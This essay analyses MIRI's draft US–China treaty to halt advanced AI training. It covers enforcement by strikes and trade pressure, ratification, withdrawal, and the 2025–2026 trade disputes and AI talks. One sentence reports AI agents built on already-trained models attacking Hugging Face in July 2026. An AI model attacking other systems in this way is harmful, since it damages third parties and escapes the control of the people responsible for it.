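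The threat is also hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. The United States would bomb a Chinese data centre only if it feared the model more than a possible nuclear war. It might also bomb the wrong building. In the earlier satellite-search example, 20 of the 21 buildings that A's analysts flagged were false alarms.

MIRI expects deterrence to work better once chips are in a few declared sites, where other states can easily watch and destroy them. But the register of these sites would also give each side a list of targets. A state with a secret site could destroy its rival's declared data centres and finish its own model undisturbed.

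MIRI spells out these actions because it thinks a clear threat deters better than an implied one, and because written rules may prevent abuse. The claim about deterrence is plausible for a weak state or a private group. Preventing abuse depends on the Council's review, which the attacker could block if it were a Council member.

### Making the treaty domestic law

Two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve the treaty before the United States could ratify it. The president could instead seek a simple majority in both houses of Congress for the same commitments. Even after ratification, American judges might not apply the treaty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an international obligation isn't automatically domestic law if the treaty leaves its execution to later legislation. Congress would therefore have to criminalize forbidden training and fund inspections.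 It might also have to compensate owners whose chips the government moved.

MIRI cites two precedents for such laws. Congress passed an act to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

The research limits would be harder to defend in court, because publishing an algorithm is a form of speech. MIRI points out that since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the First Amendment. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before it reached the Court.

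In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would ratify the treaty, and a Chinese court would be much less likely than an American one to obstruct it. An American judge could suspend the research ban in the US while researchers in China still had to obey theirs. China would then have a legitimate complaint, because a state can't use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty.

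### Slowing trade as a threat

Sanctions are the only serious penalty in the table that A could impose alone without using force. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes using trade earlier, to get an agreement. It argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal.

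International law would allow economic pressure on China to sign. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty that one state obtained by threatening force, but it doesn't extend that rule to economic pressure. A sensible deal would still have to offer China something. If signing locks China into second place, it loses by signing as well as by being throttled, and it may sign only to gain time.

The same threat could help enforce the treaty. Unlike a bombing, a trade restriction can start small, grow if B refuses to comply and end when it does. The difficulty is keeping the restriction in place long enough. B would keep its model, so the penalty deters only if p × q × L exceeds G. Suppose again that B gains $100 billion from cheating and that A has an 80 percent chance of detecting it in time. Even if A is certain to respond, the penalty must exceed

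$100 billion / 0.8 = $125 billion.

If throttling cost B $20 billion a month, which is an invented figure, A would have to continue for more than six months.

### What happened in 2025

The trade conflict of 2025 shows how long such pressure can last. In April the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent and stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. China raised its own tariffs to 125 percent and began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Ford soon had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets.

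The two governments cut their tariffs in May, but the United States then restricted sales of chip-design software. In late September it extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced rules that would have covered foreign products containing even traces of its rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and both sides suspended their latest measures for a year.

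| Measure in 2025 | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| US tariffs of 145 percent | About five weeks |
| US restrictions on chip-design software | About five weeks |
| US halt to H20 sales | About three months |
| US rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms | Six weeks |
| China's October rare-earth rules | Suspended before most took effect |

Both governments were clearly willing to impose these measures, but none lasted the six months that deterrence would require in the example, because each side could hurt the other. Restrictions that do less harm to the country imposing them have lasted longer. The American limits on China's most advanced chips date from 2022, and China kept its April licensing rules after the Busan meeting.

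Cutting off chip exports is the penalty that lasts longest, but it may have little force left, because the US can withhold only chips that it still supplies. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under an approved licence, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees few orders for it. In November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If China learns to manage without American chips, threatening to cut them off will have little effect.

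MIRI's draft would give sales of AI chips between parties a presumption of approval. China could then buy chips it can't get now, which might be the draft's most attractive offer to Beijing. The United States could stop selling them if China cheated. But every shipment would also give China more hardware to use if it left the treaty, and inspectors would have to keep track of that hardware. The Council could limit the number of chips made each year for this reason.

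Companies could face conflicting demands in such a dispute. The American government has warned in an advisory that new Chinese regulations could let China confiscate the assets of companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that the regulations aren't aimed at any country. A company with factories in China might quietly keep supplying B even if A's government had ordered it to stop.

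China also has doubts about escalation. American officials tightened chip restrictions again days before a summit in November 2026. Beijing threatened countermeasures but gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An economist quoted there thinks Beijing should keep negotiating and hold off on new rare-earth controls, which would wreck the trade truce. Trade threats are therefore credible as a short, painful warning but much less credible as a penalty that B would have to bear for a year.

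### States that never signed

Even if A and B both obey, another country could train the forbidden model. MIRI estimates that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would probably last a couple of years before somebody else did. A treaty can't bind a state that hasn't accepted it. Such a state also hasn't consented to Protective Actions, so the legal case for attacking its data centres is even weaker than for attacking B's.

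The draft relies mainly on controlling the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to anyone outside the treaty, and sales of other advanced chips would need permission. A non-party could still rent monitored chips over the internet. If it tried to build its own large models, it could face sanctions and visa bans, and eventually perhaps an attack.

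These controls would take time to work. A country that already had 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days without buying anything. KJZZ reports that Trump has said American companies won't be allowed to build data centres abroad. If he follows through, fewer new chips will end up in countries that might stay outside a treaty, but the chips already there will remain.

The controls also need the cooperation of countries without a seat on the Council, including the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, where key suppliers are based. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could follow the treaty without signing it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Taiwan would have good reason to refuse, though. Unlike the IAEA, the Council could limit the annual production of chips, Taiwan's largest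 industry, and China would be one of the Council's two members.

### Leaving the treaty

A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to destroy or hand over all its registered clusters and chip-making equipment. MIRI found no real precedent for such extensive withdrawal conditions.

The conditions on withdrawal may be so onerous that no state withdraws lawfully. A state that wants to leave in order to train a larger model won't first destroy the chips it needs. It would do better to expel the inspectors or to cheat during its notice period, when a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish 12 runs of 10^25 FLOP. After leaving, it would argue that it had withdrawn any consent to Protective Actions. Under the draft, former parties remain subject to these actions, but this depends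 on the disputed claim of self-defence.

MIRI mentions stronger barriers that it left out of the draft. Each side could install switches that permanently disable the other's clusters, or the parties could require several states to keep renewing each chip's permission to run. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. That might work for smaller states, but China and the United States would be very unlikely to move their most valuable computers to a country that a rival could persuade to seize them.

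The United States might also leave the treaty after an election. Presidents have ended treaties without asking Congress, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. China would have to consider whether one president's promise would outlast his term.

### When the limits should end

Unless both sides can accept how a pause would end, each will be tempted to end it on its own terms. MIRI would keep its limits until AI safety researchers had been solving alignment problems successfully for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments could prevent misuse. It imagines that the pause could last decades. But these conditions leave a lot to judgement, and the Council could relax the limits only by consensus, so either member could keep the pause in place indefinitely.

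A fixed term has the opposite default. If the treaty ended after ten years unless both states renewed it, either could end the pause by refusing. An approaching end also makes cheating more attractive, because the violator has less cooperation left to lose. In Gan's example, a violator could gain 0.7 and lost 1.5 if its rival caught it, so a 32 percent chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. Suppose that only a fifth of the pause remained, that the loss had shrunk in proportion to 0.3, and that the possible gain was unchanged. The necessary chance of detection would then be

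0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 70 percent.

One compromise would be to agree on a pause of fixed length and set up a new organisation at the start. When the pause ended, the organisation would specify the conditions under which developers could safely go further. States could withdraw earlier only in extraordinary circumstances. Negotiators wouldn't have to settle today what evidence of safety will look like in ten years, and the organisation could learn during the pause. But if China and the United States appointed its members equally, it could become deadlocked as easily as the Council, so the treaty would still need a default for the day the pause ended.

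I would favour a default that keeps the limits for a short time, perhaps six months, while requiring both governments to negotiate.

### Objections to the draft, and MIRI's replies

MIRI acknowledged that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to sign. It thinks leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of human extinction far exceeds the risks governments accept elsewhere. That may be true, but leaders who believed in the danger could still distrust the treaty. MIRI's better argument is that the two governments could start with smaller steps. Its appendix describes six stages, starting with a joint declaration and early research on verification. Next come secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, with binding limits later.

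Others object to banning research. MIRI doesn't like the idea either, but argues that a limit on compute can't last without a ban. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, about five H100s could do the work of today's 16 after one year, and two could do it after two years, but inspectors can't watch every pair of chips. A sudden advance would be worse because it would come without warning. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, according to one estimate that MIRI cites.

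This explains why MIRI wants the ban but not how anyone would enforce it. MIRI concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might work on a different kind of AI without being noticed. A government could also continue the research in secret, without unusual buildings or electricity use to reveal it. The ban might still slow progress considerably, because most researchers want legal jobs and publish their work. But A shouldn't assume that B is obeying the ban when estimating B's breakout time.

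The draft also gives two governments a great deal of power over everyone else. MIRI replies that no agreement can work without the United States and China, that a small council can act quickly, and that it can admit more members. Those are good reasons for both countries to have seats, but they don't justify denying the other parties a vote. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect for all parties as soon as the Council agrees. Brazil's obligations, for example, could change without its consent, and its only formal way out would be to withdraw and give up its large clusters. The draft would be fairer, and probably easier to join, if amendments that added new duties also needed approval from a majority of the other parties.

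MIRI acknowledges that its draft depends on current training methods, which need thousands of specialised chips to produce advanced AI. If developers found a way to build it with far fewer chips, or made existing models much stronger by letting them compute for longer on each problem, limits on training would matter less. In August 2025 MIRI did not think existing models were clearly capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. It warned that if such a model existed, a treaty would also have to control inference, which is harder to monitor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from models that OpenAI had already trained, so a ban only on further training would not have stopped them. MIRI thought the draft would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but each new generation of models makes that less certain.

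### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Official talks are still far from such a treaty. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, they agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also planned to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

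The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the two sides are discussing superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

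On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Under a later treaty, A could use the incident channel to send B the first notice of a suspected violation. On its own, the channel lets each government decide what to reveal.

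Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

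The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. Asked in an NBC interview what minimum guardrails would involve, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian news report. VOA reports that Trump also continues to oppose what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

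Neither government has publicly promised to report its compute or to limit training. The incident channel would fit the second of MIRI's six stages, but that stage also includes advance notice of large training runs, which is missing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia, so any discussion of guardrails will compete with chips and rare earths for their attention.
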